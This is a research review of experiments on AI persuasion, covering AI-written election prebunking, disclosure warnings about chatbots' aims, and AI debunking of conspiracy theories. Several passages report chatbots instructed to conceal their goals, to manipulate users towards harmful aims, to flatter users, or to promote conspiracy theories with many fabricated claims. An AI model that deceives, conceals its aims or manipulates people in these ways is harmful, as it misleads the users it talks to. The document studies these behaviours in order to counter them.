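Before a narrow inoculation can run, someone has to spot a coming rumour, weaken it and find the answer. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, gave most of this work to a language model. They supplied an article promoting a false claim about US elections, official information on election security, and instructions they had refined over several drafts. The model then wrote an article answering the claim in advance.

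They tested five such claims on 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 election. Each voter read either the inoculation or an AI-written article about returning to the office, and then a persuasive article in favour of the false claim. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the claim rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among voters who read the office article. It fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among inoculated voters, so the inoculation roughly cancelled out the effect of one persuasive article.

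The difference of about half a point had shrunk a week later but not disappeared. Articles that people had reviewed worked no better than those the model wrote alone. Voters also became more confident in true facts about elections, so the inoculation did not simply make them doubt everything they read.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, with 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks before the election. About nine in ten talked with a chatbot that went through scripted counter-arguments, and the rest read the counter-arguments as an article. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted rumours about voter fraud or errors in the voter rolls. Inoculation lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on the same scale. When 4,385 of the voters answered again in the week after the election, the difference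 was 0.20 points.

The chatbot did not clearly outperform the article, though with only 624 people in the article group, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. This is useful for counter-marketers because people can read an article without agreeing to a conversation.

Inoculation also lowered belief in other rumours on the same topic, which voters had not read about, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. The effect was larger than on the rumours that inoculation addressed, perhaps because voters had not just been shown articles promoting the other rumours. This suggests that even a narrow lesson can protect people against related claims.

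Trust in the national vote count rose by 0.16 points right after the lesson, but the gain was no longer clear after the election. By then, the Republican candidate's win had shifted Republicans' trust by about a full point relative to other voters', several times the lesson's effect.

The effects in both trials are small compared with those of dialogues in which an AI argues with people about a belief they have described in their own words. Szabó and colleagues tried to make inoculation more interactive. Their chatbot, part of a system called MindFort, pretended to hold misconceptions about subjects such as binge drinking and dental hygiene, and helped people argue against them. Each participant discussed one subject with the chatbot, read an essay on a second, wrote refutations on a third, and had no lesson on a fourth. After each lesson, they read a strong argument against the truth and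 rated their certainty on a 15-point scale.

Among the 61 people in the analysis, certainty fell by 0.5 points after the attack when they had talked to the chatbot, and by 2.2 points when they had received no lesson. The chatbot also beat reading and writing in some comparisons, but its advantage depends on the statistical test. In a model that allowed for differences between people and between topics, none of the three methods clearly beat having no lesson. Measured from before the lesson to after the attack, certainty fell least when people had read the supportive essay, though that difference could be chance. The attack came immediately after the lesson, so the experiment did not test whether the protection lasts.

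To find out what a general lesson should contain, Guo and colleagues used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and conspiracy theories often came with fear and invented facts. The researchers turned these patterns into a briefing with practice questions and a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false.

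In the experiment, 749 American adults received this briefing, part of it, a prompt to consider accuracy, or nothing. They then rated how believable they found 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 7. Some claims were true, and the others were false and written by AI. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On unfamiliar subjects the gap was 0.42 points wider, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.80, while on familiar ones it barely changed.

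True claims received an average rating of 5.08 or 5.09 in every group, so the briefing did not make people more suspicious of the truth. The gain on unfamiliar claims is less certain. It was only after the briefing that people reported how familiar they were with each subject, so the briefing might have influenced their answers. About 85% of those given a briefing on strategies finished the experiment, compared with 92% of the others, so those who finished it after a briefing may have been more motivated.

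A language model that rated claims while simulating Americans gained far more from the same briefing, with its gap widening by 1.29 points. A platform might therefore benefit more from giving a playbook to the software that screens posts than from teaching it to users.

### Against a persuader who keeps going

All of these experiments on AI-written lessons tested one lesson against one round of false claims minutes later. A company or campaign that pays for AI persuasion can make a new argument every day, and no trial here followed people through months of that. The evidence gives little reason to expect the effect of one lesson to last. In the second election trial, more than a third of the effect on the targeted rumours faded within about a week or two, although both estimates are uncertain.

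A counter-marketer could repeat the lesson by showing the Instagram video to the same audience every month for a year. At the same price, this would cost about $88,000, which is little by the standards of political advertising. Getting people to watch is a bigger obstacle than cost. About 88% of the audience did not watch half of the video the first time. Monthly repeats would probably reach many of the same people who watched before, while those who never watch would still hear the persuader.

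The persuader can also adapt. Guo and colleagues found that a model that knew the strategies in their playbook wrote false claims that simulated readers rated as more believable, at 2.94 on average against 2.68. The full briefing more than offset this increase, but only among simulated readers who had received it. A persuader could also avoid fear and fabrication and argue calmly from selected facts, which is close to the technique that people in the European experiment recognised least often.

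Inoculation alone is therefore unlikely to offset months of AI persuasion. It is a sensible use of a small budget when counter-marketers can predict a claim and roughly when it will arrive, as election officials can with rumours about voter fraud. Officials could have AI draft a rebuttal within hours, send it out before polling day and repeat it when the rumour comes back. When outsiders can't see what a chatbot is arguing, counter-marketers have no claim to refute in advance. They can offer only the warning half of an inoculation, by telling people what the chatbot's instructions are.

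## Whether disclosing a chatbot's aim protects people

Warning people about a chatbot's instructions draws on the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In this model, people learn over time how salespeople and advertisers work, and they use this knowledge to decide whether to go along with a message or resist it. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* explains that they can do so only once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. This recognition also changes how they interpret a message. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose Yelp listing has no hygiene grade. A reader may take the gap for a glitch until it occurs to them that someone had a reason to leave the grade out.

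Disclosure may help people resist persuasion by giving them time to think of counterarguments and by provoking reactance, the urge to push back against pressure on one's opinions. The "truth" advertisements took the same approach by exposing the tobacco industry's motives. But teenagers could see that a cigarette advertisement was an advertisement, whereas a chatbot's sales pitch looks like advice. When Salvi and colleagues had a chatbot steer shoppers towards sponsored books, only about 22% said afterwards that they had noticed any bias.

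### A general warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence warning. It said that language models can sound confident without being balanced, may have motives beyond informing people, can be prompted by users to persuade or manipulate, and may present one side of an issue. It did not say what the chatbot in the experiment would do.

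The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In one, people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the other, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the person's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%).

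The true size of the cut is less certain than that range suggests. People who saw no warning moved by about 8.4 points on average on a 0 to 100 scale, and the warning reduced that by about 2 points, or about a quarter. Orchinik and Rand instead calculated a percentage for each topic and version of the experiment, then averaged the percentages with more weight on the precise ones, which can give a different result. Some of the 8.4 points may also be ordinary drift in people's answers, which can't be separated out because nobody had a neutral conversation for comparison. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real effect.

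In the second experiment, one group also received an intent disclosure, which named the direction in which the chatbot would argue. Their views changed 3.5 points less than those of people who got no warning, compared with 3.2 points less for people who got only the general warning. The difference is negligible, perhaps because the direction becomes obvious once a chatbot starts arguing.

Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. The warning therefore did not make people much more suspicious of AI in general, but neither experiment tested whether it also made them resist a chatbot with a socially useful aim.

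A general warning doesn't require the chatbot operator's cooperation, so a health agency or an election office could run it as an advertisement. However, the people in these experiments read the warning just before they started talking to the chatbot. Nobody has shown that a warning seen on Instagram a month earlier would work.

### Why an identity label adds nothing

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared an identity label, which EU law has required of chatbots since August 2026, with an intent disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults each talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies, chosen because chatbots had been persuasive on them in the past. The chatbot had instructions to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal.

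One group saw no notice. A second saw a card saying they were about to talk to an AI, and a banner repeating this throughout the chat. The third group's card added the position the chatbot would argue for and the opening of its instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the identity label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure.

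About 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said so, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because identity labels also fail when people are unsure who wrote a message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it. Yet neither a label crediting the message to an "expert AI model" nor one crediting a human expert significantly changed its effect. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. A simpler explanation is that the label does not disclose a motive.

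People learned the chatbot's motive from the intent disclosure and reacted much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. They found the chatbot more manipulative, looked harder for flaws in its arguments and rated it 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they were not clearly angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions after asking about the policy, so their results cannot establish that the reactions caused the resistance. It is also unclear whether people responded to the chatbot's aim, its method or its secrecy. Orchinik and Rand's result suggests that the direction of the argument mattered least.

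### Disclosure during the conversation

The largest reduction came from an interface that pointed out manipulation as it happened. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a small tag under it, which they could open to see the tactic and the aim it served. People with the interface moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for people without it, a reduction of 78%.

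An outsider could not yet build this tool for someone else's chatbot. The tags were reliable because the researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. When two of the researchers identified the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with either of them.

Even when they could see the tags, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They disputed its claims far more often, and in about 40% of their messages they offered no resistance.

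### Warnings that lowered trust but not influence

Disclosure worked much less well in shopping. Salvi and colleagues told some shoppers in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and marked those books "Sponsored". The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. On an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, the share was 22.4%. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others, and shoppers who knew about the promotion had little reason to refuse a book that sounded good.

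Flattery was also hard to counter. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot. The banner did not clearly change how willing they were to make amends or how right they felt, although a small effect on how right they felt is possible. People have less reason to look for flaws in what a chatbot says when it takes their side than when it argues against their views, as it mostly did in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

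*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a similar gap between people's opinions of the chatbot and its influence on them. After a disclosure halfway through the session, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the direction in which their attitudes moved did not change. The disclosure always came at the same point, so the researchers could not separate its effect from the effect of time spent in the session. Together, these experiments suggest that a warning protects people best when they can see that the chatbot has an aim they do not share. Companies that sell through chatbots can often avoid giving that impression.

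### Limits outside the experiments

Even where disclosure reduces a chatbot's persuasive effect, much of the effect remains. In the British experiment, the chatbot still moved people by 6.3 points after they read its instructions. A persuader could make up for the reduction by reaching twice as many people.

The experiments with political chatbots measured opinions right after a single conversation, and no participant saw the same notice day after day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to such notices. In interviews Smith and colleagues held while designing their interface, some participants thought repeated warnings could become a burden.

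A hostile operator may also lie about its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Hiding the aim can also make a chatbot less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, still nearly twice the share on the search page. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues ran for eight weeks lost far more of its influence. An operator who evades a disclosure rule by being discreet may therefore persuade fewer people than one who could argue openly.

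Finally, the studies required people to keep talking. Participants had to complete two rounds in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, three rounds in Orchinik and Rand's, and at least seven messages in Smith and colleagues'. Outside a paid study, people could close the window after reading that a chatbot had been instructed to change their minds. Disclosure might therefore protect people better than the experiments suggest, but there is little evidence that it would lead many of them to stop talking to the chatbot.

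### The cost to honest campaigns

That evidence comes from *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports an earlier experiment by the same pair with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to contact them. The descriptions differed in whether a person or a chatbot would talk to them and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. Using a chatbot made no difference to people's willingness to take part. An aim to persuade lowered it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale in Britain, but had no clear effect in the United States.

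Their opinion of the campaign fell much more. People found persuasive outreach less acceptable than informative outreach, saw it as a greater threat to their freedom and were keener to avoid such campaigns in future. They also rated the organisation behind it about 0.4 points lower in both countries. Using a chatbot separately worsened responses on all these measures, lowering ratings of the organisation by 0.55 points in the United States and 0.48 in Britain. In general, using a chatbot had a larger negative effect when the campaign aimed only to inform people, which is how a health agency might describe its own chatbot.

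These people judged a description of an opposing campaign on a subject they cared about deeply, so smokers who want to quit would probably be less critical of a chatbot that offers help. But people who had talked with a chatbot reacted similarly. In the experiment with 60 policies, those who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable than those who saw only the identity label, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. The identity label alone did not have these effects.

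Telling people that a health chatbot is an AI, though, may make it less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue with people about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when the researchers said it was a person. People saw the supposed human as more neutral, which seems to explain much of the gap.

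Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no such gap among 955 people who discussed a wider range of beliefs and were told their partner was either an AI or an expert. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI about health, or have become warier of it over time. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who suspected that the supposed human was a chatbot, so the remaining participants may have been easier to persuade. In any case, a health agency could get the larger effect only by lying about who was talking.

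Opponents can also use warnings against an honest chatbot. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics talked with ChatGPT, which had instructions to correct them truthfully. Some first read that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message reduced the correction's effect by 28% and made people argue back more. A cigarette company could try a similar message against a chatbot that helps people quit. Warnings can reduce belief in true claims as well as false ones, so they help people tell the two apart only if they reduce belief in the false claims more.

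Disclosure by both sides could still help the one with less money. Suppose a persuader's chatbot talks with 80% of a town and a health agency's talks with 25%, and each conversation moves a person 10 points towards the view of that chatbot's sponsor. If the effects simply add up, average opinion moves 5.5 points towards the persuader. If disclosure halves the effect of both chatbots, the shift falls to 2.75 points. But if only the agency discloses, the shift is 6.75 points, which is worse for the agency than no disclosure.

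## Whether AI counter-messages can match AI persuasion

Disclosure removes only part of a chatbot's influence, so a counter-marketer still has to answer its arguments. Researchers have tested answers written by people, answers written by AI, and the leaflets health agencies already have.

### People against AI

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether a person or an AI was writing to them. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

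The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat AI, but AI did better than every group. They ran a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and brought back 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the positions that everyone would argue. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The last group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

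| Human persuaders | Shift in participants' views, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI moved participants by about 13 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. No individual human did reliably better than AI. The best performer, a debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points.

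Practice against the AI did not help much. Forty-three of the debaters returned to spend eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

The fourth experiment tested how well AI and human canvassers could persuade people to give money. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Participants who talked with AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. AI's effect was more than three times as large, though giving up part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. About four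 and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation.

### Why AI had the lead

The AI answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. A conversation with AI therefore contained about 37 checkable claims, far more than a person had time to type.

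To test whether this explained the lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write messages as short as the debaters' and wait as long before sending them. The number of claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The same pattern held across all the groups of people and AI systems in the first two experiments, where the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers could not tell why. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the reader, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

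Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the other side had made things up.

A counter-campaign staffed only by people is therefore at a disadvantage. Even the champion debaters would need about three conversations to move opinion as far as AI did in two, and few health agencies can hire debaters that good. Conversations with AI are also far cheaper.

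The experiment may exaggerate the gap in two ways. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the human persuaders had to type every answer from scratch, whereas helpline staff could use prepared replies. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a family doctor might do better with a long-standing patient.

### Whether truth has an edge

If both sides use AI, counter-marketers no longer write more slowly than their opponents, but they still need an advantage to make up for a smaller budget. Being right might be one. Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either that it was true or that it was false. By choosing unsure participants, the researchers avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who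 differ in many other ways.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The second experiment used the public version of GPT-4o, which followed the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory 97% of the time. It raised belief by 11.9 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when debunking one.

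The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more common with debunking than with promotion. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of the promotion group. Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth in it, while debunking led a smaller number to drop the theory almost completely.

It is less clear which AI people preferred. In the first two experiments, participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and more informative, but in an analysis combining all four experiments, the debunking AI received better ratings.

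In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its checkable claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, so the instruction made debunking more effective than promotion.

This happened partly because the AI failed to make the case in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did make the case, it kept about 64% of the effect it had without the accuracy rule, because it could still mislead people with selected true statements. An accuracy rule therefore helps a counter-marketer but does not guarantee success, and a hostile operator has no reason to adopt one.

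The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they promoted a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when they debunked one. These effects were larger than GPT-4o's, but neither promoting nor debunking was consistently more effective. When promoting, Claude made false claims 41% of the time, Grok 82% and Gemini 89%.

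OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other three models. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was told to convince. A model's developer can therefore give accurate beliefs an advantage that debunkers cannot create for themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues see a risk in this, because a company that decides which positions its model will argue could favor one side even if both have equal access to the model. A persuader whom GPT-5.2 refused could also have switched to one of the other three models.

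The advantage for truth was clearest in what people were willing to say in public. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22 points. After promotion by Claude or Grok, the proportion who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance, and the increase for Gemini was smaller.

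Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. This could help a counter-marketer with little money, since people who have changed their minds would pass on the correction for free. But the study used imaginary posts, because the researchers did not want anyone to publish conspiracy theories. Strangers on the internet may also worry less about their reputations than study participants do.

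### Why AI debunking works

The people in those experiments were unsure what to believe, but counter-marketers also have to reach people who are already convinced. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues studied Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and rated their confidence in it at about 81 out of 100. In the second of two experiments, 903 people described their theory and the evidence for it. GPT-5.2 then either discussed the theory with them, wrote them one message about it, or chatted with them about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

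| What people received | Average fall in belief | Share who moved from thinking the theory true to thinking it false |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation about their theory | 14.6 points | 23% |
| A single message about their theory | 11.8 points | 17% |
| A conversation about something else | 1.4 points | 1.5% |

The single message kept about 79% of the conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). Most of the benefit therefore does not require a long conversation, which is the hard part for a health agency to arrange. The agency would still need to find out what each person believes and why, perhaps with a short form on its website, because the message responded to the person's own evidence.

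The other experiment, with 1,290 people and an earlier model, showed how much the effect depends on that evidence. The usual conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, but when the AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points. Under those instructions, the AI relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken the debunking, although such notices reduced the effect of chatbots that argued about politics.

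Shorter replies also seemed to work. An instruction to be brief halved the word count and cut claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, yet belief still fell by 13.8 points. This is in tension with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI wins through volume. However, the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so it may have missed a modest one. The brief AI also made more claims than the restricted AI in the contest with the debaters, although the two teams counted claims differently. Evidence chosen to answer one person's own reasons could plausibly persuade as well as a longer general list.

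Some people resist whatever the AI writes. Wardle and colleagues analyzed the transcripts from the original 2024 debunking experiment and found that resistance was strongest among those most invested in their theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as gullible, and one told it that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues want researchers to check whether a failed attempt leaves such people more convinced than before, because an average could hide a few people who hardened their views among many who softened them.

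The evidence on how long the effects last is mixed. In the 2024 experiment, the reduction in conspiracy beliefs persisted for two months without much change. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again after 5 to 10 months, most of the effect on political views had gone. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

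The longer interval or the subject may explain the difference. People hear arguments about government policy all the time, while someone who has given up a theory about the moon landings may not come across it again for months. This decay helps counter-marketers because a persuader's gains also fade, but it most benefits whoever can afford to keep talking to people.

### AI against ordinary health material

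A health agency considering a chatbot already has web pages and leaflets. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," says the computer scientist Sharath Chandra Guntuku in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*. He was the senior author of a trial that compared a chatbot with existing public health materials. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. HPV is a virus that causes cervical and other cancers.

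The trial included 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the vaccine or might not have had it. On average, they rated their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received nothing. A second spent at least three minutes reading their own government's material on the vaccine, which was about 600 words long. The other two spent at least three minutes chatting with GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It replied in its usual style to one of these groups and in short, conversational messages to the other.

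Immediately afterwards, the official material raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.48 for the usual chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational one. After 45 days, only the official material still had a detectable effect, of 0.17 standard deviations. No group was more likely than the parents who received nothing to report that their child had been vaccinated.

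The trial was a little too small to measure the later effects well, and newer models may be more persuasive than GPT-4o, as they were in the conspiracy experiments. Conversation also had a practical drawback in the trial. Seventy-two parents in the two chatbot groups opened the survey but left before answering the main question, compared with nine in the group that read the official material, which was half the size of the two chatbot groups combined.

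The result can be reconciled with AI's victory over the debaters, who had to type their facts slowly. A government web page supplies several hundred words of facts at once, and the usual chatbot wrote about 820 words per parent, so neither had much more information to offer than the other. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, but the strong performance of a single message in *Just the Facts* also fits it.

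Chatbots did better in two other HPV trials. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, Sehgal and colleagues reported that discussing the vaccine with GPT-4 Turbo raised American parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did. However, parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session.

The other trial measured what parents did. Hou et al. (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave parents of Chinese schoolgirls a chatbot they could consult whenever they liked for two weeks. In that time, 7.1% of them had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents without the chatbot. Parents with the chatbot were also more likely to have consulted a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% against 17.6%).

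This is the best evidence here that a health chatbot can change what people do. It does not show that the chatbot was better than a leaflet, because the other parents received neither. Parents also had access for two weeks, so they could ask questions as they thought of them, which they could not do in a single three-minute session.

AI can also help produce ordinary advertisements. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed 614 Australians aged 16 to 25 50 advertisements against vaping. The researchers had made 25 with AI, and the other 25 came from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the FDA, with the logos removed. Participants rated the AI advertisements slightly higher on four of five measures, by 0.09 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Labels crediting the advertisements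 to AI, to the World Health Organization or to both made little difference.

People helped the AI produce these advertisements. *Co‐Designing AI‐Generated Vaping Awareness Materials With Adolescents and Young Adults* describes an earlier, fully automated batch, which a small group of young people rejected. They complained that the pictures did not match the words, the vaping devices looked unrealistic and the language sounded false. The researchers then gave the AI examples, refined its drafts over several rounds, combined the words and pictures by hand, and asked more young people for comments.

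The ratings do not show whether anyone vaped less, but they suggest that a small agency could produce advertisements as good as the existing ones more quickly. Leung and colleagues note that Australian researchers were warning about vaping among young people from early 2018, but that the first mass media campaign did not begin until 2021.

Participants found such advertisements 0.25 points less convincing when they were about manipulation by the industry than when they were about addiction. The difference is small and concerns opinion rather than behaviour, but it doesn't support the idea that AI counter-marketers should concentrate on exposing the company behind a product, as the "truth" campaign did.

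### AI replies that backfired

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part. On social media, a counter-marketer might instead have an AI reply publicly to people who post hateful or false content, a practice known as counterspeech. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tried this with 2,664 X users who had posted hate speech. Some received an AI-written reply tailored to their post, some a standard reply, and some no reply.

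According to the summary in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026), the tailored replies increased toxic language, while a standard message that warned of consequences reduced later hateful posts. The debunking experiments would lead a counter-marketer to expect the opposite. One possible reason is that a stranger's public reply can feel like an attack, whereas a private conversation allows someone to change their mind without an audience. The people in the debunking experiments had also described their beliefs because a researcher asked them to.

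The problem also occurs outside AI. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a research review, found that replies to hateful posts sometimes reduced further hate and sometimes encouraged it, depending on who replied, how they replied and how researchers measured the result.

Cima and colleagues tested ways of tailoring AI replies to toxic Reddit comments. They gave an AI different mixtures of information, such as the messages before the comment or the user's earlier posts, and asked people to judge the replies. Replies that drew on both the conversation and the user's history seemed more persuasive than general ones, but several other kinds of tailoring made replies worse. The judges were not the people who had written the toxic comments, however, and the AI was a small model that is now several years old. In *Debunking with Dialogue?*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević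 gave three models, including GPT-4o, strategies from psychological research for countering conspiracy theories, and the replies were often generic, repetitive or superficial.

AI can also help people write their own replies. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, asked 550 people to answer posts that cast doubt on vaccines. Those who wrote with AI rated the effectiveness of their replies at about 6.0 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.7 for those who wrote alone. They also felt that the replies sounded less like themselves, and they were no more willing to post them. The study did not measure whether the replies changed readers' minds. A health agency that gave its supporters such a tool might therefore get better replies without getting more of them.

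### When people hear both sides

Most of these experiments exposed each person to only one persuader. In everyday life, someone may talk to a company's chatbot on Monday and a health agency's on Thursday, and the second conversation may undo only part of the first one's effect or more than reverse it.

The nearest test comes from the conspiracy experiments. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, then used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below the start.

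A counter-marketer would rarely have such good conditions. The correction came immediately, and the AI that gave it could answer the specific claims the participant had just read. The researchers also told participants that the first AI had deceived them, which may explain much of the correction's effect. A health agency usually cannot see what a rival's chatbot has told someone, and the rival is unlikely to admit that the chatbot was deceptive.

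A rebuttal may achieve less without a confession. The advance rebuttal in Linegar and colleagues' first election trial did no more than roughly cancel out the effect of one misleading article.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) put both sides in the same conversation. The experiment involved 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. One AI encouraged a course of action, and a second AI was instructed to counter its latest argument. The researchers were studying conformity, meaning whether people go along with a second AI that appears to have been persuaded, rather than competition between two sponsors.

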